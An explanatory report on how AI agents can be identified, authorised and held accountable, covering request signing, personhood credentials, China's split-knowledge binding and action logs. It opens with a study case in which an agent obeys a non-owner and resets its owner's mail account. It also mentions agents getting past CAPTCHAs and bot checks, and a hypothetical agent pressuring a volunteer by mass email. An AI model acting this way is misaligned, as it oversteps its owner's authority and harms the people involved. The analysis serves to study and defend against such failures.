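One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, gave Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash agreed, but later revealed that a secret existed. Natalie then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but when she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the entire mail account, which it called the "nuclear" solution. Natalie approved, and approved again when Ash asked if she was sure. Ash then reset the account and lost access to its mail.

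Ash warned that the step was drastic and asked for confirmation before going ahead. But it asked Natalie, and the decision about the account was Chris's.

The study also documents agents that complied with other requests from non-owners, weaknesses that let people impersonate others, and a partial takeover of a system. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples, so the study doesn't measure how common such failures are. They also report attacks that failed. Their set-up went against OpenClaw's security advice, which is that its agents are not meant to serve several people and that untrusted people shouldn't have direct access to them. They also gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line. Most real operators are probably a little more cautious, but any agent with a public email address, including Paul Harmon, receives messages from people its operator has never met.

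OpenClaw's design helps explain the mistake. At every turn, it adds the persona file, the agent's instructions and a profile of its user to the model's input, which also includes any message from a stranger as text. The model therefore has to infer who is in charge largely from this text, and the agent can rewrite the user profile. Display names don't help, because many services let people choose any name. Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing displayed identity with verified authority.

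In computer science, a confused deputy is a program that lends its authority to the wrong person. Besides causing immediate damage, it leaves misleading evidence. If Ash had needed a delegation token to reset the account, the token would have listed Chris as the subject and Ash as the actor. Natalie's name would not have appeared, and anyone tracing the reset would have been led to Chris, who hadn't asked for it. A token ties an act to the person whose authority the agent used. To find out who gave the order, an investigator would need a record of the conversation, preferably one that nobody could alter afterwards.

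A better prompt might have made Ash more likely to question Natalie's request, but a check outside the model would be more dependable. If the mail service had required a fresh approval from Chris's own login before any reset, it wouldn't have mattered how persuasive Natalie was. Similarly, if a hotel's website tricks Alice's planner into choosing the £900 suite, the cap on the payment card will still stop the purchase.

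### NIST's project and the agents it leaves out

Booth and colleagues raised many of these problems in their February 2026 concept paper, mostly as questions to industry. They asked how to bind an agent's identity to a human's so that a person can approve what it does, how to handle authority when an agent acts for somebody else, and how to trace an action back to a human authorisation that nobody can later deny. They also asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and how to give an agent the minimum access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. They planned to use the answers to design a demonstration with commercially available products.

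The comment period closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November, reports over 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration as planned. NCCoE, the part of NIST running the project, has released a summary of the comments and accepts further ones on a rolling basis. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". NIST has also begun a series of blog posts, most recently *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), but there is no practice guide yet for companies to follow.

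In the first of those posts, in August, NIST was fairly optimistic about agents inside companies. A company can register its own agents, and OAuth and SPIFFE already offer ways to identify them and limit what they do. Consumers' agents are harder to handle, because the travel site has no control over how Alice's planner identifies itself. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is developing credentials that tie agents to their users, but this work is at an early stage.

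NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure way is also easy. That is surely right, because making Alice's booking properly took two token exchanges and a login service that supports them, while typing a password into a chat window takes ten seconds.

The concept paper limits the project to agents inside organisations, which have more control over the agents and the systems they use. The initial effort will not address "external agents from untrusted sources", though later phases might cover public-facing agents and agents belonging to individuals. This is a sensible place to start, because an employer can require its agents to carry credentials and switch off any that don't. But MJ Rathbun, miraholt31 and Paul Harmon all approached volunteers from outside, and the volunteers had no token or certificate to check.

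## How can a website check an agent it has never met?

Alice's agent could show the travel site a token because both sides trusted the same login service. Most agents visit sites that share no login service with them. Until recently, such a site could check little except the browser name the agent's software sent and the network address it connected from. Since 2025, some agents have also signed their requests, which gives the site good evidence of where they come from, as long as their makers want the site to know.

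### Browser names and network addresses

Every web request can include a line of text, the user-agent string, that names the visitor's software. The sender can put anything in this line, so a scraper can call itself Google's crawler. Anyone with an ordinary copy of Chrome can change the string in less than a minute, according to Google's slides for a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Even an honest agent may have to call itself Chrome if it runs on Chrome's engine, so that pages display properly, and it then needs another way to announce that it is an agent (Meunier and Major, 2026, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*).

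A network address is harder to fake, but it often identifies the wrong party. An agent in the cloud connects from an address that belongs to a hosting company, which rents the same range to many customers. An agent on Alice's laptop connects from her home address. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six agents and several older tools to websites they had built for the test. The cloud versions of two agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, each arrived through more than thirty networks, because their makers route traffic through home internet connections. The researchers also tested a free bot-blocking tool from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. It let in cURL, a simple download program, even though cURL gave its real name. The researchers think this happened because cURL connected from their university's address.

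### Signing a request

In May 2025, Cloudflare proposed a stronger check called Web Bot Auth. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a finished standard for attaching a cryptographic signature to a web request. Suppose Alice's planner visits the website of a small hotel that has never heard of the planner.

The company that runs the planner publishes its public key at a fixed location on its own domain. When the planner requests a page, it uses the matching private key to sign a short text containing the hotel's domain name, the location of the public key, and the times at which the signature begins and ceases to be valid. It then adds three headers to the request:

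| Header | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | Where to find the public key |
| `Signature-Input` | What the signature covers, which key made it and when it expires |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |

The hotel's site, or a security company that screens its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the site can record the visit under the key's location, and can admit, slow down or block any other request signed with a key from there. It keeps a copy of the key for later visits. Where speed matters, Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests sending the page first and checking the signature afterwards. The site can then penalise a bad visitor when it comes back.

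The hotel and the planner's company need no contract, shared password or common login service for this, which is the main advantage over the tokens in Alice's earlier booking. However, the protection is fairly weak. In its minimal form, the signature covers the hotel's domain but not the particular page, so anyone who intercepts a request can reuse its signature elsewhere on the site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to the trade journalist Luis Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*.

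The signature also doesn't cover the contents of a form unless the agent adds a digital fingerprint of them, so a signed booking request doesn't by itself prove that the planner entered those dates. If someone steals the private key, the company can only remove the matching public key from its domain and wait for every site to refresh its stored copy, which takes up to a day with the settings in Meunier and Major's example.

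### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves only that somebody holding a key published at a certain location signed the request. To link that location to a company, the hotel has to know who controls the domain. That is easy with Google, which names its agents' domain in its documentation. A domain registered last week would be much less informative. Meunier and Major add that the signature doesn't reveal who operates the agent, whether it is benign, or whether the request is authorised.

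An agent's authenticated identity doesn't show that the visitor is an AI. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, observe that an ordinary script can use that identity too. They propose a CAPTCHA in reverse, a puzzle that is easy for language models and hard for simple programs. Each puzzle is a long passage followed by a question about the facts in it, and eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly. This could help a service that wants agents but not scripted junk, though it wouldn't keep out a human who pasted the question into a chatbot.

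One signature may also stand for many users. Rijo notes that Amazon's service for running agents signs their browser traffic with the service's own key, though Amazon plans to give customers separate keys. If the freelancer ran Paul Harmon there, websites would see Amazon's signature. The designers left individual users out on purpose. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the charter of the group standardising the protocol, puts authenticating an agent's user outside its scope. Meunier and Major also warn against tying a key to one person, because websites could use it to track that person.

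Cloudflare wants to give sites some of that information another way. Its *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that agents hide users from websites. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes one remedy, a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. The hotel could then ban a customer who made false reservations without turning away Alice, who uses the same planner. Cloudflare has also announced a coalition to take its ideas on delegation to standards bodies, but hasn't named the members. Cloudflare sells such controls and so has an interest in making the problem sound large, but the problem is real for a site that can only block an entire agent or admit all its users.

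The hotel can't tell from any of this whether anyone is supervising the planner, because the signature looks the same whether Alice is watching every click or has forgotten about the agent.

### Who signs so far

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The IETF approved the Web Bot Auth working group's charter in October 2025 and expected the group to submit the main specification for approval by April 2026. The group did not adopt the protocol as its own working draft until 1 September 2026, and that version expires in March 2027.

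Companies are already using request signing. In August 2025 Cloudflare created a category called "signed agents", for agents that end users direct and whose requests carry a valid signature. Lee's *The age of agents* lists the first members as ChatGPT agent (the only agent in the AI Agent Index that signs its requests), Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Google has since started signing too, but it calls this experimental, signs only some requests, and tells site owners to keep checking network addresses and user-agent strings.

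Meta appears to be testing signatures on requests from Muse, its personal agent, which browses and shops from cloud servers. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that Jérôme Segura, a researcher at the bot-detection company DataDome, has seen signatures on some of Muse's requests since about 12 October, though still on relatively few. Meta has announced nothing, so Segura is guessing that this is a test. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic to the sites Cloudflare serves is automated, and Meunier and Major write that most web requests still have no signature.

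### An ID for each agent

A signature may lead only to a provider that is running a million agents. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session. They compared it to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as the type of aircraft. People dealing with the instance could use its ID to look up information, including any safety certifications and whom to contact to shut the system down. Chan and colleagues thought IDs were most worthwhile for systems that make payments or contact real people, and Paul Harmon contacts real people.

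*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) places these IDs among a larger set of shared systems outside the agent. One binds an agent to the legal identity of a person or company, and another collects reports of incidents. Together they could let the volunteer complain about Harmon's emails without learning the freelancer's name. If the emails carried an ID, the volunteer would quote it in a report to whoever issued it. The issuer would look up the account behind the ID, then forward the report to the freelancer or suspend the agent.

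An ID's usefulness depends largely on who issues it. The 2024 paper describes an implementation for companies that deploy AI systems, and a company that rents out agents knows which customer started each one. But if the freelancer assembled Harmon from free software, no such company is involved. The freelancer would have to issue the ID, and any complaint would go to whatever contact address the freelancer had entered, which might not work.

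### Registries and decentralised identifiers

A site could look up an unfamiliar agent in a registry. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), another draft, describes a standard file in which a signing agent's provider can publish the agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. Registries would list where to find these files. The hotel might learn that the planner exists to book travel and seldom makes more than one request per second. The provider supplies this information itself, so it is best treated as a promise. If the planner starts making a hundred requests per second, the hotel at least has evidence that the provider broke that promise.

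Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) don't need a central registrar. An agent's operator generates a DID from a public key, and whoever has the matching private key controls it. The DID points to a document, often stored on a blockchain, that lists the agent's public keys and ways to reach it. Other parties can add verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the agent, such as an auditor's confirmation that it passed a test. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* argues that central registration suits agents badly because operators can copy and retire them at machine speed on platforms that share no registrar.

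The same paper assumes that an attacker can register valid DIDs at negligible cost. An operator with fifty invented personas could therefore give each one a valid identifier. The paper proposes another layer that ties the agent to a human and commits collateral before the agent acts. This would make fifty personas expensive, but somebody the hotel trusts would still have to verify the human. Credentials have the same weakness, since the hotel must decide whose to trust. Otsuka and colleagues found that companies selling identity products for agents use incompatible formats and rely on different authorities, so a credential that one site accepts may be useless at another.

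### Card payments

Card networks are better placed than most to decide whom to trust because they already have rules that bind banks and shops. In October 2025, Cloudflare worked with Visa on the Trusted Agent Protocol and with Mastercard on Agent Pay. Both rest on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth, and Rijo reports that the work later led to the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands. In Visa's outline of its protocol, an approved agent signals to the shop that it intends to look at or buy something, and sends data on whether the shop already knows the customer. It can also send payment details.

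For Alice's booking, the hotel would learn more from this than from a bare signature. It would know that a card network had approved the agent and that a paying customer was behind it. Alice's bank has checked who she is, and if she disputes the charge, the network has a procedure for deciding who bears the loss. The hotel would still not know whether she had asked for a quiet room. These checks also apply only to purchases. Paul Harmon, MJ Rathbun and miraholt31 offered free code to volunteers, and no bank was involved.

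### Agents that would rather not be recognised

All these schemes identify only agents whose operators want them identified. Meunier and Major accept this, writing that their protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". An operator can also abandon one domain and start again on another. MJ Rathbun's operator could have bought a domain under a false name and signed everything the agent did. Websites would then have recognised the agent wherever it went, but the operator would have remained anonymous.

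The objection applies to dishonest operators, but not to honest ones whose agents misbehave. AISI did not want to hide from GitHub. If its network had signed every outgoing request at a point the agents could not reach, GitHub could have found out who was behind miraholt31 and telephoned the institute. AISI would also have had to block Tor, because an agent could have used it to send unsigned requests. The signature goes to the website and not to its other users, so GitHub would have had to label the account for Demir to benefit.

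Signatures also protect an honest provider from impostors. A scraper that claims to be Google's agent can't produce Google's signature. But Google currently signs only some of its requests, so a missing signature doesn't prove that the claim is false.

### Turning away the unsigned

Website owners could put pressure on agents to sign their requests by refusing those that don't. Loosemore recommends "No signature, no entry" for software that asks an organisation to do something on a customer's behalf. This works at an entry point meant for agents. On an ordinary web page, people's browsers don't sign requests either, so a site would first have to tell unsigned agents apart from human visitors. Meunier and Major warn that an unsigned request is not evidence that the visitor is a machine, is human or is evading anything.

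In early 2026, Fayolle and colleagues tested the usual defences against AI agents: several kinds of CAPTCHA, Cloudflare's free tools, and a computational puzzle that makes mass visits require a lot of computing. OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, got past all of them, as did Claude for Chrome when it ran on one of the two models tested. Neither agent identified itself. ChatGPT Agent, which signs its requests to identify itself, got stuck at Cloudflare's Turnstile check.

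The researchers did better with fingerprinting, which combines technical details of a visitor's connection and browser. It separated all six agents from humans, and the agents' "stealth" modes often made them easier to detect. However, the human visits in the comparison came from two of the researchers' own machines, running Chrome and Firefox. A real hotel gets visitors with old phones, unusual browsers and privacy software, and it may lose a booking each time it mistakes one of them for an agent. Agent makers can also read the study and correct the details that identified their products.

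Refusing unsigned agents has drawbacks even where it works. The protocol lets anyone with a domain publish a key, but a site still has to decide which keys to accept, and many will leave that to Cloudflare. About 23% of websites used its services in May 2026, according to figures that Fayolle and colleagues cite. In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Agent Community objects that operators have to apply to Cloudflare for recognition, comply with its policy and generate enough traffic, and that Cloudflare removes those whose traffic dries up. A student whose agent visits twenty sites a day might never qualify. Agent Community calls this process both quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping, and both descriptions seem fair.

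The IETF's *DRAFT Charter* warned against creating new "choke points" around the identity of automated visitors, and the approved charter requires the working group to avoid bottlenecks and address the effects on the openness of the web. A technical standard that lets anyone sign still can't oblige a shop to accept a newcomer's signature.

Signing can also hurt an agent, because a shop that wants to keep out a competitor's assistant can block it far more reliably once it signs. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, states that Amazon has deliberately blocked Muse from its shop, while other sites have accidentally stopped agents with prompts meant to check that a visitor is human. If an agent that signs is blocked, its maker will be tempted to have it pose as Chrome instead, as long as that gets it in. Website owners who want agents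 to sign will have to treat signed agents better than unsigned ones.

A site can limit unsigned visitors without refusing them. The hotel could let anybody read its pages and compare prices, and apply the limits that Loosemore recommends for people and agents alike only at booking. Cloudflare itself argues that the distinction between bots and humans is becoming less useful, since "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". A small developer's agent could still do most of its work, though everyone would face some inconvenience.

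The hardest case for all these checks is still an agent that works inside Alice's own logged-in session. Unless the hotel checks the visitor's fingerprint and finds something odd, it has no reason to look for a signature. Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are developing a protocol called PACT. *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a way to verify legitimate traffic without tracking users. Others propose digital proofs that a real person is behind an account, but Alice could truthfully supply one and then let her agent do the booking.

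## Can people be held to account online without giving up anonymity?

People can be held to account anonymously up to a point. A site can limit each person to one account, and keep out anyone it has banned, without learning their name. But people who lose money because of an agent usually need a name before they can claim it back, and somebody must have recorded that name. Designers disagree about whether the site should hold it, government agencies should hold it and release it only for a legal investigation, or nobody should.

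### One credential per person

In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else about them. An issuer, such as a government, charity or company, gives each person at most one. The holder can use it at many sites, with a different pseudonym at each. Neither the sites nor the issuer can link those pseudonyms through the credential, even if they pool their records. The proposal assumes that AI systems cannot appear in person and cannot break the cryptography. The second assumption will need rechecking as AI gets better at mathematics.

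Issuers have three main ways to check that nobody enrols twice. They can ask for an existing identity document, measure a part of the body such as the iris, or ask people already enrolled to vouch for newcomers. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists but weaker evidence that they haven't enrolled before, because a person with two separate circles of friends might get two credentials.

Suppose Alice enrols with an issuer that has 40,000 members. Her phone generates a secret number and a matching public key, and never sends the secret number to anyone. The issuer adds the public key to its list and doesn't let her add another. When she joins a forum, her phone combines the secret number with the forum's name to produce her pseudonym there.

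A toy version needs only multiplication and division. Give each site a public number, multiply it by itself as many times as the user's secret dictates, divide by 23 and keep the remainder. If the forum's number is 5 and Alice's secret is 6, the sum is 5⁶ = 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8. The same sum for a hotel site, and for another user called Bob, gives these pseudonyms:

| | Forum (number 5) | Hotel (number 7) |
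|---|---|---|
| Alice (secret 6) | 8 | 4 |
| Bob (secret 9) | 11 | 15 |

Alice gets 8 every time she signs up at the forum, so the forum can refuse her a second account. If it bans user 8, she cannot rejoin under a different number. At the hotel she is user 4, and the hotel cannot tell that its user 4 is the forum's user 8. With numbers this small, anyone could work out her secret by trying all 22 possibilities. A real secret has dozens of digits, which leaves far too many possibilities to try.

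Alice could still cheat by inventing a pseudonym, so her phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, the same technique that lets an agent prove which program it is running. It shows that the pseudonym comes from a secret matching one of the keys on the issuer's list, without revealing the secret or the key. The forum learns only that user 8 is one of 40,001 people.

### What the limit stops

An operator who wants 1,000 accounts at the forum now needs 1,000 people's credentials. Email addresses and phone numbers don't set a comparable limit, because one person can collect many of them.

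In practice the limit would be looser. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that nobody has to depend on just one. If the forum accepts credentials from three issuers, one person can hold three credentials and open three accounts, so 334 people are enough for 1,000 accounts. If the forum also allows three accounts per credential, which the proposal permits, 112 people are enough.

That still seriously hinders a large campaign, but it does much less to hinder deceptions like those described earlier. Under the looser rules, an operator could get accounts for fifty Paul Harmons with six people's help. Deceiving Demir took only two accounts, miraholt31 and Lena Brandt, and one person's credentials would have covered both.

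People could also sell or lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if sites set no limits, where people prove their personhood and then hand the account to an AI. Limits make this expensive. If people lent their credentials for £20 each, an operator would pay £20,000 for a thousand, and would have to pay again each time the credentials expired and the forum asked for fresh proof. Each lender would also risk a ban from the forum, with no spare credential to get back in, though somebody who badly needs £20 may accept that risk.

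Limiting how many accounts a person can have doesn't stop Alice from signing up honestly and then letting her agent use the account. Adler and colleagues describe a fraudster who hands a single verified dating profile to an AI. A site can forbid this, but it then has to detect it, perhaps by noticing that an account is active around the clock.

Adler and colleagues also see a use for openly lending a credential to an agent. The agent could present proof that a real person is behind it. If that person failed to deal with harm the agent caused, the site could suspend them, which would temporarily prevent them from verifying any other agent there. A site could also discover that fifty agents belonged to one person without learning who that person was.

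If GitHub had required such a proof in February, MJ Rathbun's operator could have supplied one and stayed anonymous. GitHub could then have banned the operator as well as the account, which would have helped Shambaugh, but he still would not have known whom to hold responsible. Adler and colleagues accept that suing the person behind an agent depends on identifying them, "which a PHC [personhood credential] alone does not achieve".

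### World ID and the European wallet

The largest system of this kind is World ID, run by World, formerly Worldcoin. World built it by offering people cryptocurrency to have their irises scanned (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). Adler and colleagues cite World's figure of 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. They note that several countries had investigated World ID and some had restricted it, though some of those restrictions were later lifted. They did not assess whether it meets their requirements, and they disclaim any endorsement. However, their paper has close ties to World ID. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the company that developed it. An employee of that company contributed to the paper's ideas, and two of the paper's three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI.

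In March 2026 World released AgentKit, which lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an agent. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that it works with x402, Coinbase and Cloudflare's payment protocol for agents. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans*, the supported agents now include Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun. A site can check that a unique human is behind the agent, but not whether that person is monitoring it.

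A World engineer interviewed in DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human* argues that it is extremely difficult to reason about accountability for agents without proof of a human. That may be true, but knowing that a responsible human exists is not enough to hold them to account if nobody can find them.

The European Union is building a Digital Identity Wallet, an app that holds verified identity documents and lets the user choose which details to reveal. Estonia's information systems authority (RIA) says in *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* that people don't have to use a wallet, but every member state must offer at least one by about the end of 2026.

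Many EU states will probably be late in launching their digital identity (EUDI) wallets. In the spring, Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quoted the EU's cybersecurity agency as writing that in early 2026 "no EUDI Wallet has been deployed or certified". The more recent *EU Digital Identity Wallet*, by the compliance firm GDPR Local, gives the deadline as 24 December. It describes wallets in France, Italy and Austria as live or in advanced pilots, and lists Bulgaria, the Netherlands and Malta among the countries reporting delays or partial functions.

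The documents in the wallet identify their owner, so it is not currently a personhood credential. Adler and colleagues suggest building personhood credentials on top of documents like these, which could eventually let Alice use a wallet to prove that she is a distinct person without disclosing anything else.

In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) doubt that a user-controlled wallet can make agents accountable. The user can choose to disclose nothing, and nobody wants to approve each disclosure for an agent that makes thousands of decisions. If the user is unwilling or absent, an investigator has no built-in way to get the user's name. He, Shan and colleagues helped build a Chinese system that deals with this by leaving the name with the state.

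### Who can learn a name, and when

The oldest approach is real-name registration, in which a site asks for an identity document and stores the name with the account. The site then holds far more personal information than it needs. Adler and colleagues point out that criminals can get past such checks with AI-generated images of documents or with purchased photographs of real people holding up their passports. They add that every real-name system has produced a black market in verified accounts.

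The Chinese design, called split-knowledge binding, splits the link between an agent and a person between two government agencies. Suppose the freelancer lives in China and wants to register Paul Harmon. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, checks the freelancer's identity and face through its national identity app. It then sends a reference number, say 7731, to the State Information Center, an institution under the national planning agency. The ministry records that 7731 belongs to the freelancer but never learns about Harmon. The Center links the same number to Harmon's cryptographic key and public address without learning the freelancer's name.

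Harmon, an AI agent, receives a credential showing that it belongs to a verified person. When a service requires proof, Harmon generates it from the credential, and the service keeps a record of the call. If Harmon defrauds someone, a legal authority can order the Center to hand over Harmon's reference number, and then order the ministry to supply the name linked to that number.

| Design | What the site learns | Who can learn the name | When |
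|---|---|---|---|
| Real-name registration | The person's name | The site, anyone who steals its records, and any authority that can demand them | From sign-up onwards |
| Personhood credential | That a real and distinct person holds the account | Nobody, from the credential alone | Never, unless the person reveals it or other data gives it away |
| Split-knowledge binding | That the agent belongs to a verified person or organisation | A legal authority that compels both agencies | When that authority orders a trace |

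For an ordinary operator, split-knowledge binding has advantages over showing a passport to every site. Sites have no name to leak or sell, and a thief who breaks into one of the two agencies gets only half of the link. The freelancer also has a different number at each organisation that uses the ministry's service, so those organisations cannot use it to combine their records.

But both agencies belong to the same state, and He and colleagues write that no technical barrier stops a government from ordering both to cooperate, for a good reason or a bad one. Nobody notifies the person whose name the authority obtains. Each agency can log its own step, but no outside body can currently combine the two logs, because that would reveal the names the split is meant to protect.

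Cryptographers have a stronger scheme in which several parties each hold part of a key and, for example, three out of five must cooperate before anyone can recover a name. The system's designers concede that this would resist abuse better, but they did not use it because they would have had to rebuild the ministry's national identity service, which already returned anonymous reference numbers. They also say that in practice the state would appoint the five parties.

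Split-knowledge binding does little to limit how many agents one person can run. The freelancer passes the face check once and can then link any number of agents, each in a short extra step. A criminal who pays a stranger to pass that check can run many agents in the stranger's name, and a trace will lead to the stranger. A site that bans one of the freelancer's agents will not recognise the next one. China's State Information Center can cut off all of them together, but by its own rules it acts only on a formal request from an authorised government agency. The state can therefore identify a person whom the site has no way to ban, whereas a personhood credential lets a site ban a person without anyone being able to identify them.

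### What China has deployed

The ministry's identity service is already established, and its rules took effect in July 2025, a year after privacy advocates criticised the proposal. The layer for agents is newer. In July 2026, He and colleagues, who work for the organisations involved, wrote that it had been built and was being tested internally. They planned to launch it publicly by the end of September, but no launch appears to have been reported since. They give no figures on use, and outsiders cannot inspect the system. Registration is voluntary under current law, but a service can refuse agents that lack the credential.

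The safeguards are less advanced than the technology. He and colleagues recommend an independent oversight body, expiry dates for tracing powers, and published statistics on how often authorities use those powers, but the system has none of these yet. The operators also haven't decided which agencies may order them to cut off a person's agents, or how that person could appeal.

China is also issuing agent IDs through what appears to be a separate programme. Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 agents received identity codes in July under a new set of national standards. Xinhua's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) describes a centre in Xiamen that registers agents, verifies their identities and helps them find one another. The centre began trial operation on 18 September, following one in Beijing. Neither report mentions splitting the information that links an ID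 to a person between two agencies.

### People without papers

Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures Adler and colleagues cite. A personhood credential based on passports would exclude them, and refugees could lose their credentials when they cross a border. Adler and colleagues reply that issuers can use other methods, such as vouching, and that sites should require the credential only for optional extras. They add that 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity that works for online transactions, and that some might find a personhood credential easier to get.

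Keeping the credential optional may be hard. Adler and colleagues argue that people with trustworthy agents will want to verify them, and that other users will therefore come to see unverified agents as suspicious. They present this as an advantage. But the same reasoning applies to people, and elsewhere in the paper they worry that readers will dismiss what unverified people write. A refugee without a credential would then be under suspicion even on a site that didn't formally require one.

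### Surveillance

The mathematics prevents sites from tracking Alice by comparing credentials, but they can still recognise her by her browser or by what she writes. A dishonest site could also ask her to upload her passport, supposedly to renew the credential. Adler and colleagues acknowledge these risks, but reply that the credential might make it harder to track people through email addresses or phone numbers they reuse across sites, and that a standard renewal process might give dishonest sites fewer opportunities to ask for extra documents.

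Privacy also makes a lost credential harder to cancel. If the issuer has kept no record of which key is Alice's, it cannot tell which one to cancel when she loses her phone. The issuer could keep an encrypted record, which weakens her privacy, or make every credential expire quickly, which means she must renew hers more often. Adler and colleagues leave this choice to the issuer.

Implementing rules may also weaken a law's privacy protections before anyone can use the product. GDPR Local reports that the campaign groups EDRi and epicenter.works accuse the EU of this with its digital identity wallet. They say the draft rules weaken the protections against tracing and the right to use pseudonyms, and add compulsory face checks that the original law did not require.

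The Chinese design creates a further risk for people because each person's reference number is the same for all their agents. The State Information Center can therefore build a profile of everything those agents are registered to do, and needs only one answer from the ministry to identify the person. According to He and colleagues, a separate number for each agent would prevent this but make it harder to trace several agents or cut them off together.

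### Powerful issuers and dissidents

A single issuer could decide who counts as a person online. It could also cheat by adding 1,000 invented keys to its list and using them to open 1,000 accounts, each with a valid proof. Adler and colleagues want outside auditors to guard against cheating, and several competing issuers so that people can leave one they distrust. Competition helps only if sites accept the smaller issuers, but a site that wants to prevent sock puppets has a reason to accept as few as possible, since each extra issuer lets everyone open another account.

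Dissidents depend on anonymity more than most people do, but a hostile government could refuse to issue them credentials. If enrolment requires special equipment, the government could also keep that equipment out of the country. A credential from a foreign issuer would then help only people who enrolled before the ban or while abroad. Even those who have one may keep quiet, because it is hard to trust a proof they cannot check themselves. Adler and colleagues treat these as risks for designers to manage and do not claim to have solved them.

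He and colleagues think that leaving names with the state, which they call escrow, can be justified where people have more to fear from companies than from the government and where courts actually restrain the authorities. Where courts do not, their advice is "do not deploy escrow here". They decline to judge whether China meets these conditions because, they say, that needs a legal analysis beyond their expertise. The system's supporters would need to supply that analysis before asking a dissident to rely on the system.

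## What records does it take to trace an act to its source?

Even if an agency or login service could supply the freelancer's name, that would not show what the freelancer had told Paul Harmon to do. Suppose Harmon emails forty other users of the library to put pressure on the volunteer. The freelancer may have ordered this, the agent may have decided on it alone, or a stranger may have planted the idea in something the agent read. The emails would look the same in each case. To tell which happened, an investigator needs records of what happened before the emails went out, and most of those are on the operator's machine.

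### Who holds which record

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "log" for any record that an AI system generates in use, including the model's inputs and outputs, tool responses, and details such as times and error codes. Six kinds of record would help explain Harmon's emails.

| Record | What it could establish | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What the bakery owner asked for and what the freelancer typed | Bakery owner, freelancer |
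| Model and version | Which model chose to send the emails | Developer, perhaps the freelancer |
| Settings and memory at the time | What the persona file and the agent's notes contained that night | Freelancer, on a rented server |
| Tool calls | Which commands the agent ran, and what came back | Freelancer; GitHub and the mail provider for calls that reached them |
| Credential | Whose permission the agent used | Mail provider, GitHub, any login service |
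| Human approval | Whether anyone agreed to the emails beforehand | Freelancer |

The hosting company has the server's disk but normally no reason to read it. The model's developer may have a surprising amount of information, because the agent's software has to send the model its instructions and recent results before each step. If Harmon used only one company's model, that company would briefly have had a record of most of what happened. An operator who switches between companies, as MJ Rathbun's did, splits that record among them. One developer might have the request that led to the first ten emails and another the request that led to the rest, and neither would have reason to contact the other.

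An investigator who has every log might still struggle to connect them. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent's calls to different tools are logged separately, and that a call typically doesn't refer to the instruction or consent behind it. They cite a survey in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into what their agents communicated to one another. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that the memory systems agents use may not support an investigation, and that a deployer may be unable to monitor everything users put into them.

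*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent's developer build the logging, that its deployer protect the logs and set up alerts, and that whoever runs the software coordinating several agents keep their records consistent. For Harmon, the publisher of the free agent software would have to build the logging, and the freelancer, who has the most to lose if the logs are good, would have to do everything else.

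*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes recording eight things about each action: what the model proposed, which automatic checks it passed, who approved it, what actually ran, what changed as a result, what the agent had been reading, which software it was running, and which other agent had asked for the action. Each has its own field because free text is hard to search. In one of the paper's tests, a text search for the automatic checks involved in an incident returned mostly irrelevant results, with only 1.3% relevant, while a search of the structured records returned no irrelevant ones.

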